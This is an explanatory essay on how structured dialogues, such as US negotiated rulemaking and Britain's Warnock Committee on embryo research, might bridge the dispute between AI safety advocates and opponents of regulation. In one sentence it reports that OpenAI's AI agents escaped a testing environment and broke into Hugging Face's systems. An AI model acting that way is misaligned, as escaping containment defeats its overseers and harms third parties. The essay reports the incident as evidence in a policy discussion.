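# Forums and institutions for dialogue between AI safety advocates and opponents of AI regulation

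## Who disagrees about AI regulation, and what a structured dialogue could change

A structured dialogue is an exchange between opposed parties with a set membership, a defined question, agreed rules and a convener, the person or body that brings the parties together and chooses the question. Governments have used such dialogues for decades to handle disputes over new technology, from embryo research to online privacy. In the dispute over artificial intelligence, safety advocates want binding rules on advanced AI because they expect severe risks from it, while opponents of AI regulation want far fewer new AI-specific rules, or none. In the United States the two sides mostly meet through lobbying, election campaigns and congressional hearings, where neither has to answer the other's arguments or work on a common text.

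### What each side wants, and why

Safety advocates disagree about how far regulation should go. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, have a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause the most advanced development, and Casar wants a new federal agency to oversee the field. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asks for less. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, told a Politico conference in September 2026 that businesses do better when they know the rules, according to White's (2026) *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*.

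The case for binding rules has gained force because AI developers now make it themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay urging companies to slow down work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and several developers, including OpenAI and xAI, backed the proposal. These companies earn money from moving fast, and one that slows down alone loses its lead to a rival. A law that binds them all would let them slow down together. Advocates can also point to real incidents, such as when OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that if nobody is held responsible for what an agent does, everyone's agents will end up attacking everyone else's. Newsweek's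 *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, cites nuclear power as a precedent, since it is a dangerous technology that the country managed to put limits on.

Opponents of regulation usually cite competition with China first. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House committee that would handle any such bill, called it "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit America and expect China to do likewise. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, says existing regulations already make AI companies responsible for harmful tools. Vice President JD Vance rejects a "one-world governance structure" and thinks a company that believes it is building Frankenstein should stop or build the defence against it. Others worry about who would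 write the rules, and may still fear the companies more than the regulators. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, said that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them and pay for the politicians who pass them.

The argument from existing law is strong for ordinary harms, where an injured person can sue and a company can pay, but weak where the harm is too large to compensate or where, as Delangue points out about agents, nobody can say who is responsible. The China argument is harder to answer, and Amodei concedes a good part of it. Amodei would accept a verifiable pause only if it were "truly global" and included China, which he thinks is unlikely. His fallback plan is to pace development in democracies while holding China back through export controls on chips, better security at the laboratories and a crackdown on distillation (training a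 model on the outputs of a stronger one). So Amodei and Guthrie disagree on a fairly specific question, which is whether those measures would slow China enough to give American companies time to spare. Such a question is called a crux, because its answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute.

### Divisions within the parties and the industry

Support for AI regulation crosses party lines, so a dialogue between Democrats and Republicans, or between companies and their critics, would misrepresent the disagreement. In September Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a bill that could require government approval before a company launches certain models. A Republican and a Democrat introduced a House bill with safety obligations for frontier developers, and members of both parties are launching a House caucus on AI safety.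 Much of the resistance comes from the White House and from investors. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) described venture capitalists and founders in San Francisco as enthusiastic about the administration's stance, days after President Trump hosted the signing of a voluntary safety pact.

The split inside the industry is plainest in election spending. Two networks of super PACs (political committees that may spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates) took opposite sides in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among its largest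 donors. OpenAI as a company, however, had backed the call to slow down. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. According to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it go to elections.

The tracker Tech Influence Watch put total spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Sledge used federal filings to count $50.7 million in the primaries alone, including $21.3 million spent for or against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-authored the state's RAISE Act on AI. Stan reports about $15 million from Public First supporting Bores and more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future opposing him, together slightly more than Sledge's figure. Bores lost to a rival who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the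 result is weak evidence of what voters there thought of regulation.

After that the networks grew cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Among those races, Leading the Future spent the most on a Senate race in South Carolina, where it put $4.8 million behind a Republican candidate who lost. Most Republicans backed by either network also lost. Leading the Future had started with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

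It matters to a would-be convener what each side expects to happen if they do not agree, because a side that expects to win outright by spending has little reason to negotiate. The midterms should have weakened that expectation. They also gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027, so opponents of regulation have less reason than before to expect that failed talks would leave them with no federal rule.

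### How polarised the public is

Political scientists distinguish issue polarisation, which is growing distance between groups' positions on a policy question, from affective polarisation, which is growing dislike and distrust of the other group. People who differ only modestly on a policy may still think each other dishonest or stupid, so a dialogue that reduces one kind of polarisation may not reduce the other.

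American voters are not far apart on AI regulation. In October 2026 the progressive polling project Navigator Research found that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12 percent wanted less. Its report, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows support for more regulation from 74 percent of Democrats, 61 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of independents. The parties differ more on how fast AI is developing. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in which about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said the pace was too fast. Most people in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. Republicans care more about growth and competition with China,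 while Democrats care more about environmental harm.

Neither party has a settled lead with voters on AI yet. A mid-September New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge on who would handle AI better (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Two weeks later, Democrats led 42 percent to 29 percent in a Quinnipiac University poll (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*). About four in ten people in the AP-NORC survey trusted neither party.

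It is less clear how much any of this affects elections. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that voters sided against data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, yet the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI ranked last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent. Opinions that are widely but weakly held leave politicians some freedom to compromise, but they also leave parties room to shape their voters' views.

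### How a bipartisan issue becomes a partisan one

The most detailed evidence on that process comes from state legislatures. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) combined a survey with four case studies in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2 percent. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, against 54 percent of all state legislators. The case studies examined AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado enacted between 2019 and 2022. The study covers only issue polarisation, not whether the legislators came to dislike one another more, for which there seems to be much less evidence in the case of AI.

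The parties agreed in general terms. About 65 percent of the legislators thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant party difference, and 73 percent called social and ethical risks a major concern. They disagreed about how to regulate, with 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans supporting formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight. The paper identifies four "partisan triggers" that can turn such a latent difference into a party-line fight.

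Some disagreements start with how the problem is defined. An Idaho bill on algorithms that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial originally required proof that the tools were free of bias. Opponents denied that there was any racial bias to fix. The Republican sponsor then dropped the requirement but kept a rule opening the tools' documentation to public inspection, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

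People also disagree about the choice of policy tool. In 2019, both parties in Illinois voted for a law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, an amendment asked certain employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. A small bloc of Republicans opposed it, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

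Which stakeholders take part also matters. When Colorado debated AI in insurance pricing in 2021, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups. No academic testified, and the vote followed party lines. When the state debated facial recognition a year later, six academics supported restrictions, only two witnesses opposed them, and the Republicans were divided.

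The last trigger is which policy subsystem handles an issue. A subsystem is the established set of actors, arguments and favoured solutions in a field such as criminal justice. The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which helped keep it out of the usual fight over policing. The authors call this tactic "subsystem shopping".

Four cases cannot show which trigger produced bipartisan support. Colorado's two bills differed in subject and in the strength of the industry lobby as well as in the presence of academics, and Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge that studying only enacted laws leaves out any bill that partisanship killed. The laws also dealt with hiring, bail, insurance and policing rather than frontier models. But the account of why bipartisanship later narrowed fits the national picture well. AI became attached to fields where the parties already had fixed positions,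 lobbying became better coordinated, and agreement on soft measures gave way to disputes over strong ones. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early harmony was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans could accept a notice requirement because it imposed little burden and implicitly endorsed the use of AI, while Democrats could accept it as a first step towards something tougher. A convener can easily produce this kind of agreement by keeping the question vague.

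### What talk can move

People who argue about AI regulation tend to disagree about several things at once, and talking helps with some of them much more than others.

Part of the dispute is about facts. Sacks calls the claim that AI will soon drive humanity extinct a "hoax", while Amodei and other laboratory leaders think the dangers are serious enough to justify slowing down. Discussion can help most with factual disagreements, because each side can state what evidence would change its mind and then look for it. But much of that evidence lies in the future, a difficulty that researchers studying why experts disagree about AI risk have run into. The word "hoax" is another obstacle, because it accuses the other side of deceit, and people rarely examine evidence together after such an accusation.

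People also disagree about values. In a Politico poll that Goddard (2026) summarised in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce the risk. Some of that split may reflect factual disagreement about what falling behind would lead to. The rest probably concerns how much a national lead is worth, which forecasts can't settle. Discussion seldom changes such priorities, but it can turn up a measure that people support for different reasons, such as transparency in Idaho.

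Financial interests also contribute to the disagreement. Investors in AI companies stand to gain from a single, light set of national rules. Better evidence about risk would not change that, but bargaining might. Companies could accept a stricter federal standard in return for relief from differing state laws, and safety advocates could give up some state laws to get that standard. Whether either side would agree depends on what it would get without a deal. Businesses also sometimes have an interest in supporting regulation. For example, the trade association for bail insurers, whose members lose business when courts release defendants without bail, was central to drafting Idaho's bill.

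Distrust is probably the hardest source of disagreement to resolve through dialogue, because people also doubt what a party they distrust says in the discussion. When Amodei promised to advocate for strong guardrails, Massie replied that the industry was writing its own rules. Much of the public would sympathise with Massie, since 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Commitments that outsiders can check should reduce distrust more than argument does, and so should a convener whom both sides accept. When Navigator Research asked respondents to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts and 21 percent chose AI companies. State legislators of both parties were about equally willing to hear academics on specific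 AI questions.

### Kinds of forum, and how to judge them

Conveners have tried several designs, which differ mainly in who sits in the room and what they must produce:

- In negotiated rulemaking, a government agency asks the parties that a rule would affect to draft it together by consensus, which normally means an outcome that no member of the group rejects.
- An expert committee hears evidence from all sides and recommends a policy to the government.
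- In a multistakeholder process, companies, civil society groups, experts and officials draft rules or standards together.
- A legislative forum or task force brings opponents before lawmakers who have yet to write a bill.
- A direct exchange between experts sets a few people who disagree to work on finding their cruxes.
- A citizens' assembly or deliberative poll gives the question to randomly selected members of the public, who hear the advocates and then reach their own view.
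- A standing committee or commission keeps the exchange going for years, with a staff and a legal mandate.

Designs as different as these can be compared by whether they changed policy, whether they changed attitudes, and whether the results lasted. A law or rule that follows a dialogue counts for little if officials would have adopted it anyway, so the fallback matters here too. The best evidence of changed attitudes comes from measuring positions and feelings about the other side before and after the dialogue. Participants' fond memories of the meetings are weaker evidence. Illinois's 2019 law on video interviews would easily count as a policy change, but the agreement behind it was already weakening two years later, when legislators had to decide what employers should report.

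## Negotiated rulemaking, in which US agencies let opposed parties draft the rule

A US agency usually writes a regulation itself. It publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues a final version, a process called notice and comment. The opposing parties address the agency rather than each other, and whoever loses can sue. Negotiated rulemaking adds a step at the start, in which a committee of the main opposing parties tries to write the draft.

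Philip Harter, a Washington lawyer, made an early case for negotiated rulemaking in a report to a federal advisory body. Harter (1982) traced the "malaise" of rulemaking to a lack of agreement about procedure and about regulation itself. Agencies began to experiment with the method in 1983, and Congress endorsed it in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990.

### The procedure step by step

The head of the agency must first decide that negotiating would serve the public interest. The amended Act, which EPA's *The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1996* (1996) reproduces, lists seven things to consider. The first three are whether the agency needs a rule, whether the rule would significantly affect only a limited number of identifiable interests, and whether the agency can find a balanced committee whose members speak for those interests and will negotiate in good faith. The next three are whether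 the committee is likely to reach consensus within a fixed time, whether the talks would unreasonably delay the rule, and whether the agency has the staff and money to support them. The seventh is the agency's commitment to use whatever the committee agrees on, as far as the law allows, as the basis of the rule it proposes.

An agency may hire an impartial outsider, whom the Act calls a convener, to find out who would be affected, ask them about their concerns and report on whether a committee is feasible, though the agency does most of this work itself. The agency then publishes a notice with the subject, the proposed members and a target date. Anyone who feels unrepresented has at least 30 days to apply for a seat.

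The committee normally has no more than 25 members. At least one is an agency official, with the same rights and duties as the rest. A neutral facilitator, chosen by the agency and approved by the committee, chairs the meetings. Consensus means unanimity unless the members agree on another definition. Members pay their own expenses, although the agency may help those who can't afford to take part and whose interest would otherwise go unrepresented.

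If the committee reaches consensus, it sends the agency a report containing the proposed rule. If it doesn't, it may report any points its members agreed on. Either way, the agency has to publish a proposal and go through the ordinary comment period, when outsiders can object and the agency can change the text. Courts can review the final rule and owe it no more deference than any other rule.

### Wood stoves

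One of the best-documented negotiations, over a standard for wood stoves, came before the Act but followed nearly the same steps. By the mid-1980s, smoke from wood stoves was a major source of air pollution in parts of the United States. The state of New York and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1984 for failing to regulate a class of often carcinogenic compounds found in the smoke. A settlement obliged the EPA to propose a stove standard by January 1987 and issue it within another year, whether or not anyone negotiated. Oregon and Colorado had already set inconsistent standards of their own, and other states were threatening to follow.

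*Negotiated Rulemaking at EPA* (Doniger, 1987) gives the view of NRDC's negotiator from the middle of the talks. The stove makers were small companies that dreaded having to pass a different test in every state. NRDC wanted to join a process that the EPA and industry had usually handled between themselves. Lawyers for both sides had independently suggested negotiating.

The committee included the EPA, the industry's trade association, NRDC, state regulators, the Consumer Federation of America, testing laboratories and makers of catalysts, which burn off some of the smoke. Harter served as the neutral convener. The group met six times between March and August 1986. It spent the first three meetings mostly on technical questions, such as whether to measure smoke per hour or per kilogram of wood. The factions first proposed limits at the fourth meeting.

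| | Industry's opening position | Environmental coalition's opening position | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoves with a catalyst (grams of smoke per hour) | 4.3 | 3 in 1988, 2 in 1990 | 4 in 1988, 3 in 1990 |
| Stoves without a catalyst (grams per hour) | 12.7 | 7 in 1988, 5 in 1990 | 9 in 1988, 7.5 in 1990 |
| Start | January 1989, in one stage | July 1988, with a second stage in July 1990 | July 1988, with a second stage in July 1990 |
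| Exemption for small makers | Two years | One year | One year |

Industry weighted its test results differently, so its limits are only roughly comparable with the others. The parties also cared about different things, so they could do more than split the difference on the limits. Stove makers work on an annual cycle, and a few months' delay at a testing laboratory could lose them a whole year's production. They asked for temporary certification, based on their own test data, whenever the laboratories' backlog exceeded six months. The other parties agreed, provided that a stove would quickly lose its certificate if it later failed badly in the laboratory. Makers also won the right to attend their stoves' tests, and in return the environmental side got a programme of random retesting.

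The industry accepted a much stricter standard than it would have written, but got one national test and protection for its production schedules. NRDC settled for looser limits than it wanted and agreed not to press for controls on stoves already in people's homes, but it got a national standard on a fast timetable. The states got limits strict enough to help them meet their own air-quality targets. The EPA got some protection from its usual opponents, because every other party promised not to sue if the final rule was consistent with the agreed text (Coglianese 1997, *Assessing Consensus*). The EPA issued the rule in February 1988, 749 days after it announced the negotiation.

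Small stove makers did less well. The trade association charged dues in proportion to production, so it had little financial reason to represent them, and the EPA assumed from the start that many would close. According to the Alliance for Green Heat, a group that promotes wood heating, hundreds of makers went out of business in the late 1980s because they could not afford the cleaner technology. The group also writes in Biodiesel Magazine's *Wood Stoves and Washington Lobbyists* that most of the industry credits the rule with saving it from a patchwork of state laws, though the makers that closed are no longer part of that industry.

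### What happens without a deal

The stove talks nearly failed at the fifth meeting, when the industry suggested that it might withdraw. The EPA replied that it would then write a stricter standard, and a representative of state regulators added that several states had their own standards ready. The industry stayed because it would have done worse without an agreement than under the proposed deal.

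Suppose a strict rule would cost a company $100 million, and that without a deal the agency will issue either that rule or nothing. If both sides think the two outcomes are equally likely, the company should accept any agreed rule that costs it less than $50 million, and advocates of the strict rule should accept any that gives them more than half of its protection. The parties can often find a rule that meets both conditions, because some protections cost little.

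But suppose the company puts the chance of a strict rule at 10 percent and the advocates put it at 90 percent. The company will pay no more than $10 million, and the advocates will insist on nine-tenths of the protection. The talks will probably fail, even though a deal could have left both sides better off than a 50-50 gamble. A court-ordered deadline helps because it leaves less room for such different expectations. Fear of uncertainty also helps. Doniger thought truck engine makers had joined an earlier EPA negotiation because they were "extremely risk averse" and wanted a way to keep selling an engine that unexpectedly missed a standard.

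Environmental groups have more reason to negotiate than industry does. They generally want a strict rule, so they will come if the talks seem likely to produce one. A company that expects no rule will usually prefer to wait, and Doniger found it hard to imagine what would draw industry in without the special circumstances of the stove and truck cases.

Negotiation can also fail when the agency prefers the rule it would write on its own, even if the law requires it to negotiate. Congress requires the Education Department to negotiate its student-aid rules. At the end of the Obama administration, the department used negotiation to make a rule forgiving the loans of students whose colleges had defrauded them. The Trump administration reopened the rule. According to The Regulatory Review's *Negotiated Rulemaking and the Borrower Defense Regulation* (2018), the new talks ended without consensus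 and the department proposed its own version.

### Whether consensus produces weak rules

Critics worry that requiring unanimity favors the member who least wants the rule, because that member can veto every strong provision until the committee settles for vague language or the weakest terms everyone will accept. In Illinois, agreement on video interviews held for a notice requirement but weakened over reporting, which suggests how this could happen.

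The two EPA negotiations that Doniger joined went differently. The stove agreement set limits that were precise to a tenth of a gram and stricter than the industry's opening offer. The truck engine committee produced a formula for penalising makers that missed emission standards. On the last day, a White House budget official took out a portable computer, and the negotiators tried different coefficients until everyone could accept the results. These are favourable examples, though, because both disputes were technical and the parties could bargain over numbers.

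In student lending, the need for unanimity seems to have prevented agreement rather than weakened it. Brookings' *Federal student lending rules a window into negotiated rulemaking* describes an Education Department committee where a member representing for-profit schools blocked consensus on several issues. The department could still regulate those issues itself, so the holdout did not win a weak rule just by refusing. If no agency had been able to act, the veto would have preserved the status quo, and the other members would have had to offer a weaker text to get anything. The objection that consensus produces only lowest-common-denominator agreements is therefore much stronger against voluntary talks than against negotiated rulemaking.

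A committee can also weaken a rule by leaving something out. The stove rule covered only new stoves, and the Alliance for Green Heat reports that decades later most stoves in American homes still predated the EPA's limits. The EPA might well have exempted old stoves even without a committee, since it would have been hard to enforce limits on stoves already in people's homes.

Other critics worry more about who is absent. Morriss (2019) argues that negotiation draws the main interest groups out of the public process and, when it succeeds, can eliminate public debate over a rule's substance. *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation* (Langbein, 2002) compared negotiated with conventional rulemaking at the EPA. Negotiation appeared to make the agency more responsive to participants but may also have produced more unequal outcomes, which fits what happened to the small stove makers.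 Public-interest groups also have trouble paying to participate. Doniger called the cost to NRDC "enormous" and warned that it would join few future talks without reimbursement. The Consumer Federation of America, which said it could not join the stove talks without financial help, went on to shape the rule's labels and warranties, subjects on which the EPA had little expertise.

### Why courts will not enforce the deal

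The parties to a successful negotiation give things up in exchange for a text that the agency can still change. In the 1990s, an Education Department official promised companies that service student loans that the department would follow any consensus they reached unless it had compelling reasons not to. The department also offered to cap their liability for mistakes at the fees they earned. The servicers held out for no liability and reached a firm consensus among themselves. The department then ignored the consensus, withdrew the cap and made them liable for government losses that it could not recover from the servicers' customers.

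They sued and lost. Posner (1996), in *USA Group Loan Services v. Riley*, wrote for a federal appeals court that the Act did not make such a promise enforceable. If it did, the public comments that follow a negotiation would be irrelevant, because the agency would already have bound itself. Posner doubted that the promise was proper, since it sounded like "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated". The court also saw no bad faith in withdrawing the cap, because nobody would dare to make an offer if its rejection limited what they could later demand.

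This reasoning protects people who did not take part in the negotiations, and a rule that made their comments pointless would be hard to defend. But it leaves the negotiators relying on the agency's self-interest. The stove parties sensibly made their promise not to sue conditional on the final rule being consistent with their agreement. An agency that rewrote such a deal would lose its protection from lawsuits and would struggle to recruit anyone for the next committee. Neither consequence matters much to a new administration that wants a different policy, as the 2018 student-loan talks showed.

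### The dispute over time and lawsuits

Congress expected negotiated rules to arrive sooner and face fewer lawsuits. Coglianese searched federal records for 1983 to 1996 and found that agencies had announced 67 negotiations, abandoned 13 and issued 35 final rules, less than 0.1 percent of all final rules in the period. The negotiated rules took an average of 835 days from the announcement of the talks to publication.

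The claim that negotiation saves time came largely from a comparison by the political scientists Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong. They found that four negotiated EPA rules took an average of 778 days, eleven months less than the 1,108-day average for the agency's more substantial rules in general. Coglianese examined all twelve negotiated rules that the EPA had finished and got an average of 1,013 days. Adding three unfinished rules, as if the EPA had issued them at the end of 1996, raised the average to 1,129 days, slightly longer than Kerwin and Furlong's average for substantial rules. Coglianese's method slightly favoured negotiation, because it measured from the public announcement and left out earlier preparation.

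Harter, widely recognised as the Act's principal architect according to FindLaw's *What Next for Negotiated Rulemaking?*, objected to how Coglianese had timed the negotiations and to the choice of cases. Harter argued that dates from official notices could overstate a negotiation's length, since some agencies had published a proposal well before they decided to negotiate. Coglianese answered that the count began only when an agency announced its plan to negotiate. Harter also pointed to a rule on leaks from chemical equipment, which took 1,823 days partly because Congress amended the Clean Air Act during the process. Coglianese agreed that this had caused delay but replied that new laws delay conventional rules too.

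Coglianese's results depend heavily on which rules are counted. Without the leaks rule, the EPA's average for negotiated rules falls to about 940 days. It falls to about 781 without a rule on farmworkers and pesticides as well, which took almost seven years after one party walked out. Excluding both restores nearly all of the eleven-month saving, so talks that succeed may well save time. But an agency can't know in advance which talks will collapse, so Coglianese's full count is the better guide to whether to start them. That count also leaves out effort, and EPA managers spent far more of their own time on a negotiation than on an ordinary rule.

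Coglianese found that opponents had challenged six of the EPA's twelve negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than for EPA rules overall. Members of Congress had repeatedly heard that about 80 percent of EPA rules ended up in court. If half is above the normal rate, that figure must have been far too high. Harter replied in 2000 that Coglianese had overlooked differences between lawsuits. The point is reasonable, since a challenge to a side issue matters less than an attack on the central bargain, and Coglianese agrees that a lawsuit does not by itself mean the process failed. Twelve rules are too few to prove much about litigation rates, but it is hard to find in them the large reduction that supporters had promised.

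Participants mostly liked negotiating. Kerwin and Langbein (1995) studied eight EPA negotiations, including the stove talks, and 78 percent of the people they interviewed said the benefits of taking part exceeded the costs. Environmental groups were significantly less satisfied than others. Only one of the eight negotiations had failed to produce a consensus proposal, so the sample leaned towards successes. In a second phase, they interviewed about 50 people who had taken part in conventional rulemakings. Of these, 76 percent said the benefits at least equalled the costs, compared with 85 percent of the negotiators, but the difference was not statistically significant. The interviews can't show whether opponents came to trust one another more, because nobody measured their trust beforehand.

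Doniger gives some evidence of learning among negotiators. The truck engine negotiators first had to understand each other's vocabulary and concerns, and they ended up with a shared language that outsiders probably could not follow. That is encouraging for relations among the negotiators, but it may make the rule harder for others to read.

### What an AI version would need

Negotiated rulemaking for AI would need an agency with the power to issue a binding rule on frontier models. Bills now in Congress would create one. Without such an agency, opponents of regulation could sit on the committee, reject every draft and lose nothing. The agency would also need a deadline it could not easily escape, like the legal deadline that backed the European Union's code of practice for AI, which companies helped draft.

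State AI laws could push companies to negotiate a national standard, as Oregon's and Colorado's rules did for stove makers. Companies will concede more to get that standard if other states are about to legislate. If Congress overrode state laws before anyone negotiated a federal standard, industry would already have the main thing it wants from the talks.

The subject of the negotiation would have to be fairly narrow. Doniger persuaded the EPA to drop a planned negotiation over where to put radioactive waste, because nobody could work out who should represent the two sides. Harter advised against talks that would force a party to compromise on something fundamental to its existence, as a ban on superintelligence would for several AI companies. A rule on how developers should check whether an agent can escape its testing environment looks much more suitable, since the parties could trade concessions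 on measurements, schedules and audits.

Choosing the members would be difficult even then. There are few frontier developers, but safety advocates range from Anthropic to people who want to stop the most advanced AI development, and a severe accident could harm people with no connection to either group. If the large companies agreed to tests that only they could afford, smaller developers could end up like the small stove makers. That would also support Massie's complaint about who writes the rules. Public funding for independent groups would help. Doniger refused to let industry pay NRDC's costs, partly because other environmentalists might suspect that NRDC had been bought.

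Speed is a more serious obstacle. Frontier models change so quickly that a rule that takes 835 days could be obsolete before it takes effect. The stove committee dealt with missing data by allowing some technical adjustments later. An AI committee would need to go much further, perhaps by specifying who updates the tests and how often rather than the tests themselves.

The White House would have to be involved from the start, because much of the resistance to AI regulation comes from there. When its budget office sent an observer to the stove talks, the office was, by its own count, changing almost a quarter of the rules agencies submitted for review. An observer can't promise that the White House will leave an agreement alone, and safety advocates would be unwise to make large concessions unless someone at the table can make that promise.

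## The Warnock Committee and embryo research in Britain

Negotiated rulemaking works best when the parties can trade numbers and dates. The British dispute over embryo research looked much less open to compromise, because one side regarded the research as killing. It began after July 1978, when Louise Brown became the first child born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. IVF often produced more embryos than patients needed, and scientists wanted to study the extra ones.

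Opponents of research held that an embryo has the same right to life as a child, so no benefit could justify an experiment that destroyed it. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) points out that some of them argued from the embryo's potential to become a person rather than from religion. Supporters replied that a potential person is not an actual one, and they expected research to improve IVF and explain miscarriages and birth defects. Meanwhile, no British law covered research on embryos outside the body.

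### Who sat on the committee

The government set up a committee of inquiry in July 1982 to recommend "policies and safeguards", and chose Mary Warnock, a philosopher with no professional stake in IVF, to chair it. The committee's sixteen members included six doctors, three people who worked in the law, two social workers and a theologian, but only one research biologist, Anne McLaren. The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) soon became known as the Warnock Report.

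The best-known partisans gave evidence instead of sitting on the committee. IVF pioneers Patrick Steptoe and Robert Edwards appeared in person, and the anti-abortion groups LIFE and the Society for the Protection of the Unborn Child made submissions. The committee heard from about 300 organisations and specialists and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. It regretted hearing from fewer minority groups than it wanted. According to Cavaliere, the evidence remains unpublished, so outsiders can't trace how it affected the recommendations.

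Abortion and contraception lay outside the committee's terms of reference. That probably helped, since both sides already had fixed positions and organised supporters on abortion. Jacobson and colleagues describe a similar tactic in Colorado, where legislators kept the debate over facial recognition separate from the usual fight over policing.

### How the committee arrived at 14 days

Most people expected the committee to say when human life begins. It declined, arguing that the question only looks factual and that any answer mixes facts with moral judgements. Instead, it asked how people ought to treat an embryo. All sixteen members agreed that an embryo deserves some special protection in law, but they disagreed about how much.

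A majority then argued that sufficiently valuable research could justify an exception to this protection, provided that scientists had no other way to do the research and held a licence. Witnesses had suggested very different limits on how long scientists could keep an embryo alive.

| Suggested limit | Stage of development | Who suggested it |
|---|---|---|
| About day 6 | Embryo starts to implant in the womb | Some groups that gave evidence |
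| Days 11 to 13 | Implantation ends | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| Day 14 | Primitive streak is about to appear | British Medical Association |
| Day 17 | Early neural development begins | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| Days 22 to 23, less a margin | Neural tube begins to close | People concerned only with whether the embryo could feel pain |

The primitive streak is a heaping-up of cells that appears on about the fourteenth or fifteenth day. Until then an embryo can still split into identical twins, so it is hard to argue that it is already a particular individual. McLaren proposed the streak as the marker, and the committee recommended making it a crime to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation, not counting time spent frozen.

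A limit set in days has practical advantages over one based on a description of the embryo. Scientists, inspectors and courts can all apply it without settling what an embryo is, and nobody can quietly stretch it. People could also accept the 14-day limit for different reasons. It fell in the right place for those who thought moral status began with individuality, and it left a margin of at least a week for those concerned about pain. People who distrusted scientists got a criminal penalty, and scientists gave up almost nothing because they could not yet keep an embryo alive for close to 14 days.

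People who believed that an embryo had a child's right to life from fertilisation could not accept the compromise on any of these grounds, so it united only the broad middle of opinion.

### Dissent in print

Three members, Madeline Carriline, John Marshall and Jean Walker, rejected all experiments on embryos. Four others accepted research on embryos left over from IVF but not the creation of embryos for research. Only nine of the sixteen members therefore supported the recommendation to allow research on any IVF embryo, including those created for research. Two members also dissented on surrogacy.

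The committee printed all three dissents in the report, with the signatures. Under a consensus rule, Carriline, Marshall and Walker could have blocked any recommendation to allow research, or the majority could have won their agreement with vague wording. Printing the dissents let the majority state a precise rule and the minority explain its objection in full. It also showed how much the two sides agreed on. The three opponents accepted that the embryo had a special status and also wanted a statutory licensing body, though one with no power to license experiments.

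However, the narrow majority made the report easier to attack, and the signed dissents gave opponents in Parliament ready-made arguments. Warnock presented the division in a positive light in the letter submitting the report to ministers, writing that "even in our disagreement we have reflected the range of views within society".

According to the report's foreword, the members' feelings "changed and were modified" as they examined the evidence. This is limited evidence about attitudes, because the members were describing themselves and nobody recorded their positions at the start. Seven members still disagreed with the majority about research.

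### From the report to the 1990 Act

Seven months after the report appeared, Parliament came close to rejecting its main compromise. Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced a bill to ban research on embryos, and in February 1985 the House of Commons backed it by 238 to 66 at second reading, the vote on a bill's general principle. Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament, shows that the supporters came from at least four parties. The Spectator's *Notes* (1985) concluded that the vote had probably ended the report's chance of becoming the basis of a comprehensive law.

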